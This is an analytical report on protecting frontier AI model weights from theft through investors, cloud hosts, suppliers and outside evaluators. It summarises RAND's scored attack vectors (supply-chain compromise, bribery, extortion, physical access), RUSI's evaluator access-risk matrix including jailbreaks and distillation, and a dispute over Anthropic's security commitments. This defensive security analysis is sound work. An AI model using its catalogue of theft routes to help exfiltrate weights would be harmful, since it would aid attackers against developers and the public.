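The exhibits show how closely Anthropic's funding is tied to its computing supply. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of cash rent, according to Rijo. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and some of Amazon's money depends on the delivery of computing capacity. An investor who pays by milestones has to learn whether the company has reached them, so such contracts regularly give investors business data. Anthropic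 redacted the targets, prices and amounts of capacity. The law allowed this because Anthropic treats the details as confidential and not material to investors.

### Funds linked to governments

A fund that answers to a foreign government is a greater concern, because the same government may run an intelligence service that wants the weights. The disclosed terms are mostly reassuring. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the largest buyer, according to court filings, was ATIC, an affiliate of Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala. ATIC paid about $500 million for shares that carried no votes. Qatar's sovereign fund joined an Anthropic funding round in 2025. MGX, an investment company that Mubadala founded with the Emirati AI company G42, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. No published term of these investments gives a fund access to model weights.

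Smaller holdings are hard to examine. A US prospectus must name the owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so a fund with 2% may not appear. Side agreements with private companies rarely become public.

Influence is harder to document than access. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek money from the Gulf. He wanted purely financial investments, but accepted that the prospect of further money could give investors some soft power. The memo is good evidence that Anthropic's leadership saw a risk, but not that any fund has asked for or received technology.

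A state-linked investor can more easily gain access to model weights when a related company builds or runs the servers that store them. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both G42 and the investment company MGX. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned AI company Humain agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI and later invested $3 billion in xAI. If frontier models run at these sites, people under the authority of a state that holds shares in the developer could have physical access to the servers. What they could do with that access depends on who administers the servers, and the public announcements give little detail about this.

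### Do the shares themselves matter?

Investors' access to model weights varies with their other contracts with the developer, not with the size of their stakes, so shareholding is probably not the main source of risk.

| Investor or host | Financial tie | Other role | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with OpenAI | About 27% | Host and licensee | Holds weights of the models it hosts |
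| Amazon, with Anthropic | 14.6%, no votes | Host, chip designer and reseller | Runs machines that process them |
| Google, with Anthropic | 13.4%, no votes | Host, chip designer and reseller | Runs machines that process them |
| Broadcom, with Anthropic | Shares and up to $42 billion in notes | Chip supplier and lessor | Indirect, through hardware |
| SpaceX, with Anthropic | No announced stake | Host | Runs machines that process them |
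| Buyer of listed Anthropic shares | Any size | None | None |

SpaceX got its position by renting out a data centre. Anyone has been able to buy Anthropic shares on Nasdaq since November 2026, but buying even a billion dollars' worth would not give an investor any more access to the servers.

Like SpaceX's rental income, a large stake gives a host's leadership a reason to be careful with model weights. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, so a theft of the weights that cut the share price by a tenth would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $16 billion.

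The best argument against treating shares as harmless is that an investor's money can also help it become the developer's host or licensee. Internal documents suggested to the FTC that more than one respondent to its study saw investment and the developer's cloud spending as linked, although one cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated them. A developer short of cash might accept a less secure host, or grant a broader licence, because the offer comes with funding. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began the study, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Shares may therefore explain how a company got access, but the hosting contract or licence determines what it can access.

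### Narrowing what investors can reach

When an investor has no other role, the developer's main task is to keep technical details out of ordinary investor reports. The developer can give total computing capacity by region instead of listing sites, and refer to engineers by role instead of by name. Investors can read sensitive papers in a controlled online room that records who opened them, so fewer copies end up in email. Hiding the names of large hosts achieves less, since many already appear in securities filings. Site plans, delivery dates and the names of staff who can approve access to weights deserve more protection.

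Observers can leave the room while the board discusses security, and the company can remove training methods and reports of unfixed weaknesses from the board papers it gives them. Many observer agreements already allow this for trade secrets and conflicts of interest. Directors are harder to restrict because they need information to do their job, but they can judge a security programme without seeing passwords or network diagrams.

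An investor that also builds rival models needs to keep its teams separate. The people who manage the investment shouldn't pass the developer's plans to colleagues who build those models, and those colleagues shouldn't have accounts on the servers that run the developer's models. Rules about files won't be enough where engineers move between companies, as the FTC found they did, because an engineer who has spent a year with a developer takes the knowledge back. The agreement therefore also has to cover what the engineer works on next. An outside auditor could check the server accounts and access logs, which is more convincing than the investor's own assurance.

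A licence can treat serving a model and studying it as separate rights. The developer could supply weights only to the systems that answer customers' queries, require its approval for any research copy, and withhold unreleased models. Microsoft would have little reason to give up rights it already has, so such limits are easier to negotiate in a new licence than in an existing one.

Governments can review and restrict foreign investment. The Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can examine even a minority stake in a company with sensitive technology or data if the stake brings a board or observer seat, a part in important decisions about the technology, or access to non-public technical information. Ordinary financial results don't count as technical information. In 2023, as Bloomberg reported, the committee made a fund backed by Saudi Aramco sell its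 stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up.

These rules push foreign funds towards passive shares without board seats, which is the safest arrangement for the weights. They don't cover contracts to host a model abroad, where the risk is greatest, because such a contract is not an investment in a US company. A Gulf company that builds a data centre for a US developer can get closer to the weights than a Gulf fund that holds shares, without CFIUS review. The US government's main power over such a site is licensing exports of advanced chips, and it can attach security conditions to those licences.

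## What expert threat models say about partners

Contracts and filings show which partners can reach a developer's model weights, but not which attackers could exploit that access. Too few thefts are public to show this either, so two research organisations have asked experts to judge the risks. RAND studied weight theft in general, including theft through suppliers and hosts. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, studied outside evaluators.

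### How RAND made its estimates

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for the government's national security side, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. There was no separate category for cloud hosts or hardware makers, although some of the industry experts may have worked for them.

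The researchers compiled a list of attack vectors, methods that could help someone steal weights, from the literature and the experts' suggestions. They kept a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real digital system. They also kept some methods without public evidence, if most experts who commented thought them new but likely, or if several experts testified to undisclosed uses.

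The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, getting around the main security system, attacks specific to AI, reaching isolated data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (spying through people). RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), which correspond to the five security levels.

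| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Intelligence agency on an ordinary operation |
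| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Leading state on a top-priority operation |

RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

The experts then scored how likely an attacker of each class was to succeed with each vector. Scores ran from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. After the first round, the researchers showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred rather than calculated averages.

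"Success" here means a useful step towards the weights, which may fall well short of theft. If a theft took three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, an attacker would complete all three 34% of the time. But each score describes a single operation. If five groups tried independently, each with a 20% chance, at least one would succeed 67% of the time.

The experts also imagined the victim as an average technology company with SL1 protection. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, so the scores probably overstate the danger to a developer attacked directly. The scores may be more accurate for some of its partners, since a small software vendor can easily be an average technology company.

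### Routes through partners

The table gives RAND's scores for the vectors that can most readily run through a partner.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and services the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code built into the developer's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate tampering with AI hardware, software or data | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
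| Vendors that hold sensitive information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Breaking into physically protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribes and willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Financial or legal leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
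| Access approved by the organisation's leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Amateurs score 1 on every row, but a crime syndicate has an estimated 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights through a product the developer uses, and an intelligence agency has an estimated chance above 80%.

Products score higher than vendors that hold information, probably because there are so many products, including printers, chat software, office wiring and security keys. In the breach of the US retailer Target, attackers got into the network through the heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial details of 110 million customers. Sometimes the supplier is the attacker. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used its products to read the classified messages of dozens of countries for decades.

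A vendor is useful to a thief only if it has something that helps the thief reach the weights, such as a password. RAND cites the breach of the US government's personnel office, where hackers based in China used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of security-clearance records. It also cites reports about Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. The attackers reportedly hacked five vendors and set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside. A data centre that disconnects its servers from the internet faces a similar risk, because it still has to let people in to repair them.

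RAND notes that an intruder can use a job in any service with access to the room, even one unrelated to computers. It describes thieves who posed as overnight cleaners at a London branch of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui and attached devices that recorded keystrokes. Such access is less useful when the hardware is physically protected. A crime syndicate scores 3 for reaching a sensitive machine but only 1 for breaking into hardware designed to resist tampering.

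The score for bribery and extortion rises from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, the sharpest jump in the table. RAND argues that recruiting someone is easier than outsiders think, because recruiters can pretend to be anyone and don't have to reveal who they work for. For example, a recruiter might pose as a campaigner for slowing AI down to approach an employee who thinks it is moving too fast. The scores don't separate a developer's own employees from a host's technicians, but each additional host gives a recruiter more people to approach.

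Leverage over the organisation is the attack vector that involves investors most directly. In RAND's example, an investor who never asks for the weights promotes a collaboration with another institution, and the developer then starts using that institution's software. This fits the evidence from filings that shares matter mainly because of the other contracts that come with them.

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret, but RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect for an organisation based in a country whose intelligence services use state power at home. Military takeover scores only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5, mainly because of the cost and the likely retaliation. But during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across their own country. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that a data centre is safe in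 a country whose own government might want the weights.

### What RAND requires of suppliers and hosts

RAND used the scores to assign protections to security levels. A defence against an attack vector is first included at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1. At SL2, the developer's security team reviews every new vendor, and an ordinary commercial cloud data centre is secure enough. SL2 doesn't cover insiders. Above SL2, the demands on partners grow quickly.

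| Level | Suppliers | Hosts and their sites |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Security that matches the developer's own; an inventory of all software; careful choice of hardware sources | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data; no machines shared with other organisations; two locked or guarded entrances on every path to the servers |
| SL4 | Source-code audits of hardware; verified records of how all software was built; vetting of investors | More guards; a log of all access; no personal devices near the servers; limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
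| SL5 | Hardware and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | A completely isolated network for storage; supervision of everyone who enters; regular, rigorous inspection of devices |

RAND's SL3 list includes a rule that no third-party service has access to the weights. Taken literally, this would exclude a product such as Amazon's Bedrock, because Amazon holds a copy of the model. But RAND also allows developers to store weights in a dedicated cloud network at SL3, so it can't mean to exclude every host.

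SL3 also requires the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to be in charge of guarding the data centre. SpaceX owns and runs Colossus 1, so Anthropic would meet this requirement there only if SpaceX's guards were as good as such a firm's or Anthropic brought in its own guards.

RAND also recommends that even authorised people work with weights only through software that makes copying hard. It suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. The technicians with physical access to a host's servers could easily outnumber all of these people.

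RAND suggests a server that accepts any code from an approved researcher but lets out only 1 gigabyte of results per person a month. At that rate, one person would need about 167 years to remove a 2-terabyte model, or about ten years after shrinking it sixteenfold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model. RAND suggests a maximum of about 50 such accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could remove the shrunken model in two and a half months, so the developer would still need to notice unusual use. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

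At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone or on general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It calls for confidential computing and for four independent layers of protection so that a single unknown flaw isn't enough to expose the weights. The hardware audits at this level would be difficult to arrange because a developer would need to see code that chip and server makers normally keep secret, and only a very large customer could insist on seeing it.

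SL5 goes further and rules out almost all ordinary suppliers, even for a company like Google that designs its own chips. If a developer relies on Nvidia, Nvidia would have to qualify as an extremely reliable source, and its own suppliers probably would too. SL5 also puts security above keeping the service running. For example, if an important system fails, a supplier's engineer is not allowed to connect a laptop to the isolated network to find the fault.

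The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL4 and SL5 requirements are therefore informed proposals, and a host that met all of them might still fail to stop a state.

### From weights to know-how

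In July 2026, RAND applied the same approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It found 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defined five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker.

Such knowledge is valuable because it reduces the computing power a rival needs. According to RAND, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a thief who learned two years' worth of improvements would need only an eighth of the computing power to reach the same result.

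The experts in this study rated threats through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. In 2024, bribery and extortion scored 1 for amateurs and lone professionals. The difference makes sense because people can reveal know-how in conversation, but not weights. Partners without access to the weights therefore matter much more when the target is know-how. An investor's engineer who works on a developer's team, or a contractor who sees how the developer grades training examples, may already have that know-how.

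RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it. A developer may choose different security levels for its weights and its insights, for instance level 4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights. But it can't protect the insights while neglecting the weights, because the weights reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

The task force that Thiergart co-leads is working on a standard for SL5. In 2024 RAND listed several SL5 measures that nobody had built yet, including secure hardware modules designed for AI. A standard could help suppliers most, because a chip maker or data-centre builder needs specifications years before it delivers. RAND's 2026 report advises any organisation that expects to need the highest security levels to start planning its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now.

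### The RUSI study of outside evaluators

RAND's 2024 vectors cover little about the experts whom developers invite to test their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers part of what is missing. It draws on 39 experts from developers, evaluation companies, cybersecurity, government and research, consulted mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google, which decides how much access evaluators get to its own models, funded the project.

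The study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models. It leaves out government evaluators, which is a large omission because the UK's AI Security Institute alone assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

Evaluators often want more than permission to ask questions. Someone who sees only a model's answers can try only so many prompts and may mistake the reason for what the model does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to give external evaluators "sufficient access", but doesn't define the term. Hurel and colleagues don't define it either. They set out what each kind of access puts at risk, using three access levels:

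- **AL1 (black-box):** the evaluator can query the model and gets basic documents.
- **AL2 (grey-box):** the evaluator also gets partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and may be able to fine-tune it.
- **AL3 (white-box):** the evaluator has full access to the weights, architecture and training data, along with detailed records of how the company built the model.

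They then name seven categories of risk. In model theft, someone obtains a working copy of the model. In capability reconstruction, someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model. Model manipulation changes the model itself, while a jailbreak gets around its safety training without changing it. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after the work has ended. The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, the harmful use that may follow.

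The Access–Risk Matrix sets seven types of access against these risks. A high rating means that the access is a main means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. Medium means that it helps substantially, and low that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings for model theft, with training data and evaluation data rated separately:

| Type of access | What the evaluator gets | Model theft |
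|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Answers to prompts, sometimes with probabilities | Medium |
| Model internals, read | Weights, architecture and internal calculations | High |
| Model internals, write | The ability to fine-tune or alter the model | Medium |
| Configuration | Standing instructions and settings | Not applicable |
| Training data | Data used to build the model, and details about it | Not applicable |
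| Evaluation data and results | Test results and known weaknesses | Not applicable |
| Environment and scaffolding | Connected tools, networks and credentials | Not applicable |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers, or details of their design | Medium |

The medium rating for queries needs care, because Hurel and colleagues count distillation as model theft, although it produces an imitation of the model without exposing its weights. RAND gave the same low scores to distillation and to working out the weights from a model's answers, with 2 for an ordinary state operation and 3 for a top-priority one. RAND warned that these estimates could change quickly, and the distillation campaigns that came to light in 2026 suggest that its scores for distillation were too low.

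Access rated "not applicable" for model theft can still help someone steal or copy a model. In another table, Hurel and colleagues list model theft among the risks of training and evaluation data, because such data could support an attempt to copy the model. Access to tools and networks has no theft rating, but it is rated high for the risk that access stays open too long. An intruder who kept that access could look for a way to the weights.

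The matrix's medium rating for infrastructure doesn't fit cloud hosts. The theft risk listed in the matrix for infrastructure is a side-channel attack, in which someone infers secrets from indirect signs such as a chip's timing or power use. A host controls the machine, which is closer to having access to model internals, a category with a high rating.

### Query access compared with access to the weights

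Suppose a developer hires two evaluators before releasing a model. One prompts the model to find out whether it will help with cyberattacks. The other reads the weights and studies the model's internal calculations for signs of hidden goals. Hurel and colleagues' full ratings for the two are as follows.

| Risk | Queries only | Reads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium |
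| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |
| Access that stays open | Medium | Not applicable |

The evaluator who reads the weights has the higher rating on three rows, and the one who sends queries has it on two. The ratings measure how much the access helps an attacker, not how much damage would follow, so counting rows understates the difference between the two. For example, both have a medium rating for stolen credentials. A thief with the password of the evaluator who sends queries could use an unreleased model until the developer noticed and closed the account, but a thief with the other evaluator's password might copy the weights, and closing the account wouldn't get them back.

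For the same reason, the two evaluators could expose different things by accident. The first might publish a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, and the developer can try to fix those safeguards. The second might save a weight file in a badly configured cloud folder.

The last row is hard to accept. A forgotten login to a system that holds readable weights seems at least as dangerous as a forgotten account for sending queries, yet only the query account has a rating. The experts may have reasoned that a thief needs to copy the weights only once, or they may not have discussed the combination. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and expect others to revise them.

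How exposed the weights are depends on where an evaluator works and what it can take away, as well as on its access level. A thief who steals an evaluator's password gets much less if the evaluator works on the developer's machines and can take away only small files of results. If the developer sends a copy to the evaluator's office, the weights can be no more secure than the evaluator's systems.

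### Controls for developers and evaluators

To guard against model theft, Hurel and colleagues propose that the developer provide an environment from which nobody can export files, use trusted execution environments when evaluators need the weights, and mark the model's outputs to trace them. The developer and the evaluator would limit access to what the task requires, record and review sessions, screen staff, and agree on how to store transcripts. Their contract would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards.

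Other controls address how an attacker could get into an account. The developer would require hardware security keys, set every login to expire automatically, and have the evaluator's security assessed before granting access. The evaluator would have to report breaches, and both sides would work through a checklist when the project ended and look for accounts that had gone unused for a while. These measures are cheap and would help with every type of access in the matrix.

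Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and assign nearly everything else to the developer and the evaluator jointly, so the evaluator has no task of its own. Giving the developer the technical controls is sensible, since it runs the systems and a small research group may have no security staff. But joint responsibility can leave each side assuming that the other has done the work, so the two would need to agree in their contract who reviews the session logs and who deletes the transcripts.

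The list of controls also has no entry for model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues consider permission to alter a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. Their closest recommendation, listed under jailbreaks, is that evaluators fine-tune models only in an isolated environment.

### What expert judgement can support

Intelligence agencies hide their thefts, so a count of public incidents would understate the activity of the most capable attackers. Experts who have worked in government or handled secret breaches can partly correct for that. They can also assess an attack route before anyone has used it, which matters when developers sign contracts for data centres that haven't been built. The ranking of routes is the most useful result, and parts of it would hold even if the exact numbers changed. For example, a crime group can exploit a supplier's product more easily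 than it can defeat tamper-resistant hardware.

The numbers themselves are much weaker. There is no list of attempts, so nobody can check whether attacks that RAND scored at 4 succeed 60–80% of the time. The scores also don't measure how often anyone tries. An attack with an 80% chance of success that one group tries once a decade may matter less than one with a 10% chance that fifty groups try every year.

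RAND's experts also disagreed most about the kinds of attack that involve partners. Their answers varied widely on supply chains, physical access and human intelligence, but were similar on ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws. The published table has one number per cell, so a 3 that everyone agreed on looks the same as a 3 halfway between answers of 1 and 5. Showing the experts tentative scores may have made their answers more alike than their opinions were.

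The scores are also more than two years old. Hurel and colleagues cite February 2026 work by Anthropic on AI models that find previously unknown software flaws. RAND's lowest classes of attacker had little chance of finding such flaws in 2024, but a small group with a good model may now belong in a higher class than its budget suggests.

RUSI also had to tell existing threats from potential ones, which its *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes as a major challenge. Some of the examples behind the matrix are real leaks, but many come from outside model evaluation. Google's funding is a reason for caution, since a developer can use a list of risks to justify giving evaluators less access. However, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions, and evaluators took part in the workshops.

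The two sets of ratings can't be combined into one ranking of partners. RAND estimated the chance that a given class of attacker would succeed against a typical company, while RUSI's experts judged how much a type of access would help an unspecified attacker. The studies also aren't fully independent, because Hurel and colleagues cite RAND's report as evidence for their high rating of access to weights.

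The RAND and RUSI studies also have gaps in coverage. RAND included suppliers and, briefly, investors, but didn't score a host's staff separately. RUSI looked only at non-government evaluators. Neither rated data-labelling contractors as a group, although RAND mentioned tampering with their work.

Better records would allow measurements to replace some of these judgements. Hurel and colleagues propose that developers and evaluators collect data on attacks and on how well controls work during real evaluations, then use it to correct the matrix. Hosts and suppliers could do the same with data on attempted intrusions, failed inspections and lost equipment. Companies are reluctant to publish this data, but they could report it confidentially to a body that released only the totals.

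## The argument over whether cloud companies count as attackers

RAND and RUSI assessed how attackers might reach model weights in general, not whether any one developer had kept its security promises. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, raised that question about Anthropic in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies but couldn't stop those working for its own cloud hosts. Jason Clinton and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replied in the comments. They disagreed with him partly about the facts, but mostly about whether a host's people are outside attackers or insiders.

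### The text in dispute

The argument was about version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy required an "ASL-3 Security Standard" for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Under this standard, Anthropic would check whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

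Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind, including hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", its own "internal employees", and state programmes that use broad techniques rather than singling Anthropic out. It left out states that target it specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws.

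A footnote to the words "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. Anthropic would guard against a "basic" insider, who has no access to "systems that process model weights", but not against a "sophisticated" insider, who has standing access or can request it temporarily. The terms describe access rather than skill, so a junior engineer with such access would count as sophisticated.

Anthropic added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". It reasoned that the weapons risk came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. It therefore concluded that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model added little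 to the risk.

### Habryka's case, premise by premise

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are corporations with their own AI models, so Habryka took "corporate espionage teams" in the list of attackers to include any such team working for them. He considered whether the exception for about ten powerful groups applied to these hosts and concluded that it didn't. He argued that a host's team wouldn't need new attack methods, and that a list including such companies would soon run past ten. But Anthropic excluded these groups for their capabilities, not their methods, and Google's Project Zero team finds unknown software flaws. The exception may fit the hosts better than Habryka allowed, although neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on it.

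He then argued that Claude's weights were in the three companies' ordinary data centres. He inferred this from the availability of Claude in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, and from Microsoft's recent announcement that it would offer Claude on Foundry. The inference is reasonable for Amazon, which copies developers' models into accounts it operates. It is weaker for Microsoft, because Claude on Foundry ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure at launch.

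Habryka's next premise was that the host controls its own buildings. He wrote that if a senior executive ordered a theft, the team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in these buildings or entry logs that the host couldn't alter. Even with cameras, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that they covered the right machines.

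Finally, he argued that a competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a running server. He cited *Confidential Inference Systems*, in which Anthropic itself had helped describe the protections that would prevent this, most of which were not standard in data centres. Laboratory attacks on protected processors give more direct evidence that such a team could do this.

Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. His concern was whether the policy constrained the company at all. He didn't think the hosting was especially reckless, and he wasn't sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

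### Anthropic's replies

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including in every cloud, and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation, and said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

Anthropic had said in its May 2025 report on the standard that it required partners to have equivalent controls, such as multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests and protections against insider threats. These can stop a dishonest technician, but they do much less to stop a host's leaders, who oversee the controls. The report lists attacks on cloud providers among the routes a thief might take, but it doesn't discuss the providers themselves as possible thieves.

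Habryka asked Clinton whether he meant that no host could extract the weights even with its executives' support, and said that if so, the matter would be settled. Clinton replied briefly that the 14 May change addressed the concern. His answer suggests that Anthropic hadn't designed its protections to stop a host's leadership, though it may well apply the same protections in every cloud.

Karnofsky, who works on the policy, also thought the May change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He counted people at a host with access to the relevant systems as insiders. He cited the US agency CISA, which defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources and gives vendors and repair staff as examples. He found this a natural category because people with authorised access are hard to guard against, and a company already has its own reasons to vet them and limit their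 number.

He also doubted that the theft would happen. He didn't think these companies had executive-backed teams for stealing from partners, or that executives were likely to approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. He also didn't think it would add much to the risk the standard was meant to reduce, which came mainly from individual terrorists and small groups. This is a good reply about risk, because if Amazon secretly copied Claude, terrorists would be no closer to having it unless Amazon guarded its copy badly. But it doesn't answer the question of wording.

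### Three meanings of "insider"

Habryka answered that he had discussed the policy with perhaps five to fifteen people, and that nobody outside Anthropic had found Karnofsky's reading natural. He guessed that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, and that most readers would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic's staff would outnumber the outsiders in the excluded group, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

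Habryka pointed out that the footnote referred to access to systems that process the weights, not authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky then said that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. He had asked around but still didn't know why the footnote was worded that way. The table shows whom Anthropic had promised to guard against under each meaning.

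| Person | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders are all who can access the machines | Insiders are all who may access the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who works with the weights | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Host technician who repairs the servers | Promise applies | No promise | Promise applies |
| Host executive who can order access | Promise applies | No promise | Promise applies, unless authorised |
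| Spy at a company that hosts nothing | Promise applies | Promise applies | Promise applies |

As Habryka noticed, Karnofsky's clarification meant the promise covered most people at a host company after all. The remaining disagreement was factual. Karnofsky guessed, though he said he wasn't confident, that people who could log in to the same machines but had no permission to access the weights would find it quite difficult to steal them.

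Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the May change by citing the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. In a separate clause on partners, Anthropic promised to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same criteria. CISA's definition uses the broader meaning, but RAND's report on model weights, which Anthropic names as guidance, almost always mentions only employees when it discusses insiders. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him.

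Under the policy, Anthropic would also resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Anthropic could therefore adopt Karnofsky's reading without anyone else's agreement, which gives outsiders little to rely on.

### What a host can do and what it has reason to do

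Anthropic's promise to withstand certain kinds of attackers concerned what those attackers are able to do, but much of its reply to Habryka was about what hosts would want to do. The risk depends on both a host's abilities and its intentions.

A host's staff can reach the servers, but reading the memory is harder. Amazon says it designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Nitro is a serious obstacle to a technician acting alone, but less of one to Amazon as a company, because Amazon designs the system and controls its updates. A newer host may have no comparable protection.

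Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. A year without an attempt would hardly test these guesses, because that would be the likely outcome whether the true chance was 6% or 0.1%.

An executive who thought only about the share price might weigh the gain from stealing weights against the risk of discovery. Suppose 30% of the company's value depends on having the best model, and stolen weights would raise the chance of having it by ten percentage points. The theft would be worth 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of discovery, it would pay only if discovery cost the company less than 30% of its value. Habryka used similar numbers in an exchange on X, where he agreed that the theft didn't look worthwhile at the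 time but thought this could change within months.

This calculation leaves out much of what would deter a cloud company from stealing a model. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States, so the executives would risk prison. They would need engineers and technicians to take part and then keep quiet for years. A cloud company caught stealing from one tenant would alarm all the others, including banks and governments. Amazon and Google would also harm a company in which they own large stakes. The stolen model would be hard to use, too, because the cloud company could only study it or run it privately, not sell it openly, and any engineer who worked with it might reveal the theft.

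Habryka compared such a theft to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a large company cheated on pollution tests despite the penalties. The scandal shows that executives sometimes take such risks, but not how often.

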